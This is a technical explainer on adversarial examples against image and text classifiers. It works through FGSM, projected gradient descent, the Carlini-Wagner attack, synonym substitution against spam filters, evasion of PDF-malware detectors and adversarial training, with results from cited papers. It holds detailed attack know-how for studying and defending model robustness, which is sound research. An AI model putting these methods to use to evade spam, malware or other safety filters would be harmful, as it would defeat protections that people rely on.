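# Adversarial examples in vision and language models: imperceptible pixel changes and synonym substitution

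## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although people would still judge it as they did before. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a famous case in which an image-recognition network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after a change to its pixels too faint to see. In text, readers can see every altered word, so attackers swap words for near-synonyms or rewrite sentences, and try to keep the meaning.

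Adversarial examples are a practical concern wherever someone gains from a model's error, as spammers and virus writers do. They are puzzling even without an attacker, because a model that classifies almost every ordinary photograph correctly can misclassify a near-copy of each one.

### From an input to a label

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image input is a list of numbers, one per pixel if the image is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour, usually scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers.

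Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual notation. The last layer produces one number for each class, z₁ to zₘ, and these raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into shares that add up to one:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest share, and that share is its confidence. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first logit from 2 to 6 increases its share to 99%. Carlini and Wagner write that the output is "treated as" a probability, which is accurate because the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. The shares also add up to 100% for every input, including a picture that belongs to none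 of the classes.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores tie for first place. An attacker wants to move an input across this boundary and uses a gradient to choose the direction. During training, a loss function measures how badly the network did on an example (commonly the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true class), and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes with the input. This gradient, written ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The procedure that computes gradients for training also computes this one, with little computation. The fast gradient sign method, described in the next section, takes a single step using only the signs of these entries.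 An attack on text has to jump from one word to another, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cheap" to "inexpensive".

### One definition for images and text

When a model correctly gives an input x the label y, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it differs from x only in allowed ways, people would still label it y, and the model gives it a different label.

For images the allowed relation is a limit on the size of the change r = x′ − x, as measured by a norm. Three norms dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, √(r₁² + … + rₙ²). The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that differ at all. They can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders, as a worked case on a 784-pixel digit makes plain:

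| Norm | Every pixel shifted by 0.1 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | 784 | 1 |

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the attacker's change, measured in the chosen norm, so a value of ε means little without the norm and the pixel scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attacked the network in its panda demonstration with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, which on that network's pixel scale matched the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

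For text, x′ may differ from x only by replacing words with others from their synonym sets, the lists of allowed substitutes for each word. The budget is the number of words replaced. Like the ℓ0 norm, it measures how many places change but not how much each change matters.

The second condition, about people, is harder to check. Experimenters can compute a norm or consult a synonym list millions of times, but they cannot ask people about every candidate, so in practice they often use the first condition as a substitute for the second. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. Later sections discuss whether a small norm does mean an invisible change and whether a listed synonym keeps the meaning.

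### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, t. An untargeted attack can move the input toward whichever wrong class is nearest, but t may be much farther away. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report targeted attack results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random.

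An attacker can look for the smallest change that alters the label, or set a limit on the size of the change, called a budget, and do as much damage as possible within it. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal changes. The smallest change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but an attacker trying to get past a filter has no reason to stop just over the decision boundary and will use the whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. For security tests, they recommend plotting accuracy as the budget grows. In one such test on the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, a targeted attack made the system classify a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup, and accuracy fell as the permitted ℓ2 change grew.

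The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the perturbation budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker has only the model's outputs or no access at all. Biggio and Roli describe a "gray-box" case in between, in which the attacker knows what kind of model it is but has neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker can then train a surrogate on similar data, attack it, and hope the result also works on the target. An adversarial example transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was made for. Biggio and Roli also doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target, since someone attacking a classifier of animal photographs knows that it takes in pixels and learned from pictures of animals. Researchers testing a defence usually grant the attacker white-box access anyway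 because they want to test the worst case.

### Errors that are something else

A model with 80% accuracy misclassifies a fifth of its unaltered test images. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker would be credited with success on these images without changing them, so the attack success rate counts only inputs that the model originally classified correctly.

Random noise also differs from an adversarial change, even when it is just as large. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why using a score that depends linearly on the input. A perturbation r changes this score by w · r, where w holds the weights. If the entries of r are random with mean zero, the expected change is zero, and increases from some pixels tend to cancel decreases from others. An attacker who knows w can choose the sign of each entry so that all the changes move the score in the desired direction.

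The term is often used for a third phenomenon, in which a network confidently labels a picture that no person would recognise as anything. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) produced such pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutated images at random and kept whichever raised the network's score for some class. Against an MNIST network, every run produced patterns for all ten digits at 99.99% confidence or more in under 50 generations. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with raw static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or above. Images built from regular patterns reached a much higher median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

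These "fooling images" don't meet the definition because there is no original x whose label a person would also give to the altered image. They show that high confidence doesn't mean an image contains a recognisable object, which is consistent with how softmax calculates confidence from the classes' scores relative to each other.

### Spam filters, 2004

The idea of an adversarial example predates the term and began with text. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied how a spammer could evade a naive Bayes filter, then the standard kind. Such a filter gives each word a weight according to how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost to every possible word change and computed the lowest-cost set of changes that would bring the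 total below the threshold. They called the result the "minimum cost camouflage" of the message.

One of their three scenarios is a synonym substitution attack, though they don't call it that. The spammer could replace up to 20 words per message, each with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and 408 after it. When the spammer could instead add any 20 words, the filter missed all 481. A filter redesigned to anticipate the synonym substitutions missed 164, but its designers assumed that it knew the spammer's strategy and costs. They also assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge of the original filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the second assumption unrealistic and proposed studying attackers who first have to learn about the classifier, an early form of the contrast between white-box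 and black-box access.

Adversarial examples can fool nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones, which add up weights. For some years researchers hoped that only linear classifiers were vulnerable. Biggio and Roli recount how Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 and found that their most aggressive evasion worked on only 0.025% of the files. The detector only seemed robust because the attack was suited to linear models. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers then built an attack that follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, and used it to evade neural networks and nonlinear support vector machines, another common kind of classifier. Their paper also reported adversarial examples made from MNIST digits. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to defeat PDF detectors of the kind they had thought safe.

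### Szegedy and colleagues, 2013

The paper that gave adversarial examples their name came from people who were not thinking about spammers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change that would move an image into another class, and expected to see the object or its background visibly transformed. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, the problem was:

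minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. Because the exact problem is hard, they replaced the requirement that the model output label l with a penalty and minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where the constant c sets how much weight the size of the change gets. They used L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, to solve this for a series of values of c and look for the smallest change that still produced l. The method is approximate for neural networks, so a smaller change may exist.

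Szegedy and colleagues produced adversarial examples for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. Their best-known demonstration used AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet. They chose correctly classified photographs at random and altered each one by an amount that is hard to see, and AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, which is less than two brightness levels out of 256 if the figure uses the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as the optimisation.

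The MNIST experiments measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by 28 for a 784-pixel image. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misclassified none of its training images and 1.64% of test images. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. The search continued until every image was misclassified, so the finding is how small the changes were, not the 100% failure rate. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial change, caused a 5% error rate.

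Szegedy and colleagues then gave the images made for this network to five others, with these error rates:

| Network tested | Unaltered training images | Images altered to fool the 100-100 network (0.058) | Gaussian noise (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100 network itself | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder-based classifier | 0.57% | 2% | 3.1% |
| Linear, weak regularisation | 6.7% | 28.9% | 15.6% |
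| Linear, medium regularisation | 10% | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| Linear, very strong regularisation | 21.2% | 21.1% | 22.7% |

Regularisation here is a penalty on large weights during training. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a "relatively large fraction" of examples carries over to other models. That claim is weaker for this network, as the first column of figures shows. The very strongly regularised linear model got 21.1% of the altered images wrong and 21.2% of the unaltered ones, so nothing carried over to it. Transfer was much higher for other pairs, and error rates across the experiment ran from 2% to 87.1%. Images made for the very strongly regularised model caused error rates of 34.4% to 76.2% on the other five, although the changes were also larger, at 0.14.

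All these networks had learned from the same images, which alone might explain their shared mistakes. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves with no image in common. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second, and this time altered test images. Examples made for the 100-100 network, trained on the first half, caused 26.2% errors in the other network trained on that half and 5.9% in the network trained on the second half. This third network's error rate was 2.1% on unaltered test images and 2.4% on images with noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a size of 0.1, its error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. The direction of the change evidently carried over between networks with no training image in common, even when the original change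 was too small to cause many errors.

Szegedy and colleagues also reported two results that foreshadowed later work on defence. Continually mixing new adversarial examples into the training data brought a small MNIST network's error on ordinary test images below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for dropout, a standard regularisation technique. This gain is little evidence of how well the network would resist a new attack. They also calculated the maximum factor by which each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a difference between two inputs. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 for the eight layers with learned weights, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small enough product would prove that no small change to the input could alter the output, but a large one is inconclusive because the worst cases of separate layers need not coincide on any real image.

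## How pixel perturbations are computed, and why the error is often confident

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples by running an optimiser on each image repeatedly, with a series of penalty constants. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one gradient computation per image is often enough. They derived this method from an argument about linear models, which also explains much of why networks are so confident when they misclassify altered images.

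### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier can respond to changes too small for an image file to record if all its inputs change at once. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per pixel value and discards anything finer, so it would make sense for a classifier to ignore such changes.

Such a classifier computes a score s(x) = w · x + b, with one weight in w for each of the n inputs and a constant b. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. If the attacker may move each input by at most ε, no term can exceed ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that limit in every term by raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The largest possible increase is therefore

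ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The perturbation that achieves it is ε · sign(w), and reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. The ℓ∞ norm of this perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows with n.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. A linear model with two classes gives it a score s, which is positive for the right class and negative for the wrong one, and softmax gives the winning class a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−|s|)). If every weight has size 0.01, with mixed signs, and an attacker moves each input by one brightness level (ε = 1/255), the worst-case shift in the score is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or 5.9. A photograph with a score of +2, which the model classifies correctly with 88% confidence, then drops to −3.9, and the model chooses the wrong class with 98% confidence.

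Random signs have almost no effect. Each input contributes +0.01/255 or −0.01/255 with equal chance, and the sum of n = 150,528 such terms typically has a size of √n × 0.01/255, or about 0.015, which changes the model's confidence by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Choosing the signs makes the same amount of change √n, or about 388, times as effective.

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, made the same comparison on a real network. ResNet50, a widely used network, correctly classified 83.0% of their 200 ImageNet photographs. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.02 from every pixel value did not change its accuracy. When they kept the size at 0.02 but took the signs from an attack on ResNet50 itself, accuracy fell to zero. Since both changes have the same ℓ∞ norm and the same ℓ2 norm, the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the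 signs.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The score responds to whatever part of the input lines up with the weights, even if other parts are much stronger. In the worked example, where pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the score can span a range of about 1,500. The photograph's score of +2 remains after large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so a shift of 5.9 is large compared with that score, even though it is a tiny fraction of the range.

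Under this formula, larger images aren't necessarily easier to attack, because m may shrink as n grows. A common rule for choosing a network's starting weights makes their size proportional to 1/√n. If the weights in the example had size 1/√n, the worst-case shift would be only 1.5, and the attacker would need two brightness levels to change the label. The shift would still grow with the number of inputs, but in proportion to √n instead of n. Researchers disagree about whether linearity is the cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, which a later section discusses.

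### One step along the signs of the gradient

Neural networks are not linear, but designers build many of them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A common unit, the ReLU, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as if it were linear close to the image:

L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + r · ∇ₓL(x, y)

The gradient now plays the part of the weights w, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

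x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack changes every pixel value by ε, in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. It uses the sign because the ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel's change separately. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best step in the linear approximation is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, so pixels with larger gradients change more. To reach a chosen wrong label t, the attacker uses the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

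In the panda demonstration, the network labelled the original photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the attack on whole test sets. Two rows of the results are for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model and test set | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the error |
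|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer), MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The simplest model made the most errors but was the least confident in them. The MNIST budget is a quarter of the full brightness range, a change anyone would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each MNIST pixel encodes little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The linear argument may also explain why small images need a bigger budget, since an MNIST digit has 1/192 as many inputs as the photograph in the worked example.

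For a linear model that separates two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits, and the attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The perturbation is the sign pattern of the weights, added for one digit and subtracted for the other, and it doesn't look to a person like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

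In a deep network, the gradient describes the slope only at the original image, and the best signs may be different after a step. This matters little if any wrong label will do, but a great deal if the attacker wants a particular one. Carlini and Wagner tested attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They tried a range of step sizes for each image and counted a success if any of them produced the required label:

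| ℓ∞ attack on Inception v3 | Any wrong label | Random target label | Hardest target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated small gradient-sign steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner's own attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the average change for a random target was 0.064 for the single step, 0.01 for the repeated steps and 0.006 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The single step succeeded in only a few cases, and its average covers only those.

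### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had introduced the version with repeated steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified it as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting image in which every pixel value lies within ε of the original.
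2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Bring any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest end of that range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then restart from another random image and keep the most damaging result.

Steps 2 to 4 together form one update, in which Π stands for the projection:

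xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

If a pixel value was originally 0.50 and ε is 0.03, its permitted range is 0.47 to 0.53. A step of 0.01 from 0.525 would take it to 0.535, so the projection moves it back to 0.53. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result remains a valid image. An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the whole change rather than each pixel separately, so the projection scales any change longer than ε down to length ε.

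The attacker has to choose the number of steps, their size and the number of restarts. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) uses typical settings for small pictures of clothing, with 20 steps of 0.25ε, a random start and three restarts, and counts the worst outcome for each image. The steps add up to five times the budget, so pixels can change direction along the way. Durgule found that the loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

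More steps and restarts make the most difference against a network that already resists simple attacks. An ordinary MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3, which leaves a stronger attack little to add. They then tested a network that they had trained on adversarial examples, using the same budget:

| Attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
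|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Testing this network only with FGSM would give an error rate of 4.4% on the altered images, but at least 10.7% of the test images have a version within the budget that the network misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, a similarly trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20.

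PGD may not find the worst allowed change, because the loss in a deep network can have many local maxima, points from which every small step lowers it, and a gradient-following search may stop at a poor one. To examine this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The endpoints for each image were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and their directions from the original were almost at right angles to each other. Yet their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers.

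From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much worse changes than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist, though the experiments suggest that an attacker would be unlikely to find them by restarting the same search. A successful PGD attack therefore proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one doesn't rule out examples that the search didn't reach.

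### The smallest change and the Carlini-Wagner loss

PGD fixes the size of the change and maximises the loss. Minimum-norm attacks instead look for the smallest change that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still states the problem this way, except that any wrong label counts as an error. Attacks still solve it only approximately.

Carlini and Wagner built the best-known attack of this kind. It minimises

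‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a function that should be zero or negative exactly when the model outputs the target label t. They compared seven candidates for f on MNIST, and the choice mattered a great deal, with up to a threefold difference in the size of the resulting changes. One candidate stopped pushing once the target's softmax share reached 50%. In combination with the way they finally chose to keep pixel values legal, it found an adversarial example for only 24% of images when the target was the hardest class. The candidate they chose uses the logits and succeeded every time.

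Softmax makes the search difficult because the target class's probability barely responds to small changes near the original image, then responds steeply close to the decision boundary. A constant c large enough to start the search is far too large later, when it gives success so much weight that the size of the change hardly matters. Carlini and Wagner needed an average c of a million for the candidate objective that aims for a target probability of 50%. Logits change much more steadily, so one value of c can balance size against success throughout the search.

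Their final loss, with Z for the logits, is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The inner difference is the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the target. If the three logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, f is 2. It reaches 0 when the target's logit equals the highest of the others, then continues to fall until the target leads by κ (kappa), after which it stays at −κ. From then on, only the term for the size of the change influences the search. The attacker therefore chooses κ according to how decisive the error should be.

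The attack searches for the smallest c that produces an adversarial example, using 20 rounds of binary search in the comparison of candidates. On MNIST, values of c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but led to larger changes than necessary. The attack also writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimises v. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 without clipping.

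Carlini and Wagner's attack is slow because it solves the problem again for each value of c. In *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) proposed a faster attack that alternates between two steps. The first treats the decision boundary as flat and moves towards it by the shortest route. The second moves along the boundary towards the original image, which makes the change smaller while keeping the image misclassified. They report that their attack finds smaller changes than existing minimum-norm attacks and runs much faster than Carlini and Wagner's.

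### Where the search stops sets the confidence

An adversarial example just beyond the decision boundary gives the wrong class only a slight lead. The photograph from the worked example shows how confidence then develops as the change grows along the same signs:

| Change per input, in brightness levels | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | Right class, 88% |
| 0.34 | 0 | Tie, 50% each |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | Wrong class, 72% |
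| 1 | −3.9 | Wrong class, 98% |
| 2 | −9.8 | Wrong class, 99.99% |

The confidence of the error depends only on when the attack stops. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just after 0.34 levels, when confidence in the wrong class is barely above 50%, while one allowed a change of one or two levels continues until confidence reaches 98% or 99.99%.

Zhang and colleagues call minimum-norm attacks "zero-confidence" attacks. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), FGSM and PGD typically end on the edge of the allowed set, whereas minimum-norm attacks usually stop well inside it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fixed-budget attack may find no adversarial example for an image far from the decision boundary.

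Real networks follow the same curve surprisingly closely. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to its adversarial example and recorded the target class's logit. It rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. When a logit rises steadily, its softmax probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, steep around the decision boundary and flat again near 100%. Goodfellow and colleagues found similar behaviour when they increased ε for an image of a 4. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, and the predictions became extreme as ε grew.

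The κ parameter lets an attacker continue past the boundary by a chosen amount. If the target's logit leads the runner-up by exactly κ in a ten-class problem, its confidence must fall between two limits. The lower one applies when all nine other classes tie for second place, the upper one when only the runner-up matters:

| κ | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
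| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 88% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in most of their experiments. Wiyatno and colleagues note that a slight further change to such an image may change the model's label again. Even saving the image can be enough, because the attack treats pixel values as continuous but a file stores whole brightness levels. The 0.34 levels in the example would have to become 0 or 1. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affects an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 but does weaken their own attack, which makes much smaller changes. They repaired the rounded images by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

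Raising κ generally makes the misclassification more confident. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes examples made with κ = 0 as close to the boundary and high-confidence examples as farther away. But κ only caps the lead of the wrong class that the loss rewards, and the search may stop before reaching that cap. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), confidence on CIFAR-10 rose with κ, but unevenly. Average confidence peaked at a κ of about 1,000, below the highest value tested, and a κ of about 10 could bring confidence close to 100% if the attack was otherwise very strong.

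Mądry and colleagues combined this loss with a fixed budget by using PGD to optimise the Carlini-Wagner loss against their adversarially trained MNIST network. With 40 steps and one start, the network's accuracy was 94.0% under the standard version and 93.9% with κ = 50, compared with 93.2% under PGD on the usual loss. Setting κ = 50, which targets a more decisive error, therefore caused almost no additional errors.

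Confidence depends on the scale of the logits as well as on the distance from the boundary. If someone multiplied every weight and the constant b in the worked example by 100, the model would classify every image as before, but the score would be 100 times larger. A score of −0.05, just across the boundary, would become −5, and the confidence in the error would rise from 51% to 99.3%. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, has a similar effect. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, it increased the average total size of a network's logits from 5.8 to 482. On such a network even a minimal change may produce a confident error, so readers can tell little about an attack's strength from a reported confidence unless they know the scale of the logits.

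### Confidence far from the training data

A stopping rule explains why the attack ends up well beyond the decision boundary, but not why the model is so confident there. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves farther in a favourable direction, even into regions with no training examples, so it provides no way to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues contrasted this with a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each output falls towards zero as the input moves away from a learned centre. The outputs don't have to add up to one, so the network can give every class a low value at once. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, low enough to warn a user. Its average confidence on unaltered test digits was 60.6%.

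They found the same contrast with pure noise. They generated 10,000 random images and counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network with a softmax output did so for 98.35% of the images, at an average confidence of 92.8%. Replacing softmax with a separate output for each digit, so that the probabilities no longer had to add up to one, reduced the error rate to 68%, but the remaining errors had an average confidence of 87.9%, so softmax was only part of the problem. The RBF network made no errors on the noise.

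RBF networks are poor at recognising an object that has shifted or changed in appearance, so they have not replaced ordinary networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models with the same cautious behaviour, but every version that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack did badly even on its own training images. They concluded that the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them vulnerable to attack. This is a plausible reading of their results, but it rests on the training methods of 2014.

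### The first fast adversarial training

Since FGSM costs little more than an ordinary training step, Goodfellow and colleagues could produce new adversarial examples throughout training. Their objective gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its altered copy:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

The altered copies always came from the current version of the network. In a linear two-class model, the attack lowers the correct class's score by exactly ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so training on adversarial examples means learning to classify correctly despite that reduction. Unlike an ordinary penalty on large weights, the reduction stops mattering once the model classifies an example by a wide enough margin.

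On MNIST, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size had no comparable benefit. Two networks trained that way still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, with average confidence above 97%. This agrees with the linear argument, since training on random changes does little to prepare a network for harmful ones. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks also helped little. The error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

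Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary digits. A larger maxout network, with 1,600 units per layer, had a 1.14% error rate without it and averaged 0.782% over five training runs with it. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

The 17.9% figure comes from a test that used the same one-step attack as training. Mądry and colleagues later found that when the allowed pixel changes were large, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow set of changes FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

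## When a pixel change is imperceptible

The change to the panda was about the smallest an image file can record. Later attacks on photographs often use larger budgets, such as 8/255, with a small norm still serving as a proxy for invisibility. But an adversarial example doesn't have to be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call the belief that it does a common misunderstanding of the definition. People can notice the change and still give the image its original label.

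### Eight brightness levels

A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green or blue value by up to 8 brightness levels, about 3% of the full range. A value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136, so two neighbouring pixels that both start at 128 can end up 16 levels apart.

The same rise in pixel level adds proportionally more light to a dark pixel than to a bright one. On an sRGB screen, a rise of 8 levels adds about 8% more light at level 230, 14% at level 128 and 66% at level 20. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their attacks exploited dark regions, where a small change in pixel value can look larger.

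Visibility also depends on the pattern of the change and on the part of the image it covers. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual shading (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). Eyes are most sensitive to patterns between these extremes, and grain that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in grass or cloth. Attackers can choose the pattern to some extent. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text together, to either low or high frequencies. With a budget of 8/255 in both cases, the attack success rates on 400 samples were 79% and 82%.

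Whether a change is visible also depends on viewing distance and magnification. A picture 15 cm wide and 256 pixels across, seen from 61 cm away, has pixels that each cover about 3.3 minutes of arc, while normal eyesight resolves about 1. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is coarse enough to see at that distance, but it blurs into an even tone beyond about two metres, and zooming in makes it visible again. Sharp vision covers only the central 5 degrees or so of the visual field, so viewers who keep their eyes on the middle of a large picture miss fine changes near its edges. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that viewing time matters, as does whether people have a reason to search for differences. The value of ε alone therefore doesn't determine whether a change is visible.

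### Large norms that look like nothing, small norms that change the picture

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole image by one pixel, which looks subtle to a person but has a large norm for most images. If a 224 × 224 greyscale image shows a black square, 100 pixels wide, on a white background, moving the image one pixel to the right turns 100 pixels white along one side of the square and 100 black along the other. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 1, almost 32 times a budget of 8/255. Its ℓ2 norm is 14.1, twice what it would be if every pixel in the image changed by 8/255. Raising the ℓ∞ budget to 1 would permit this change, but it would also allow the attacker to substitute any other image.

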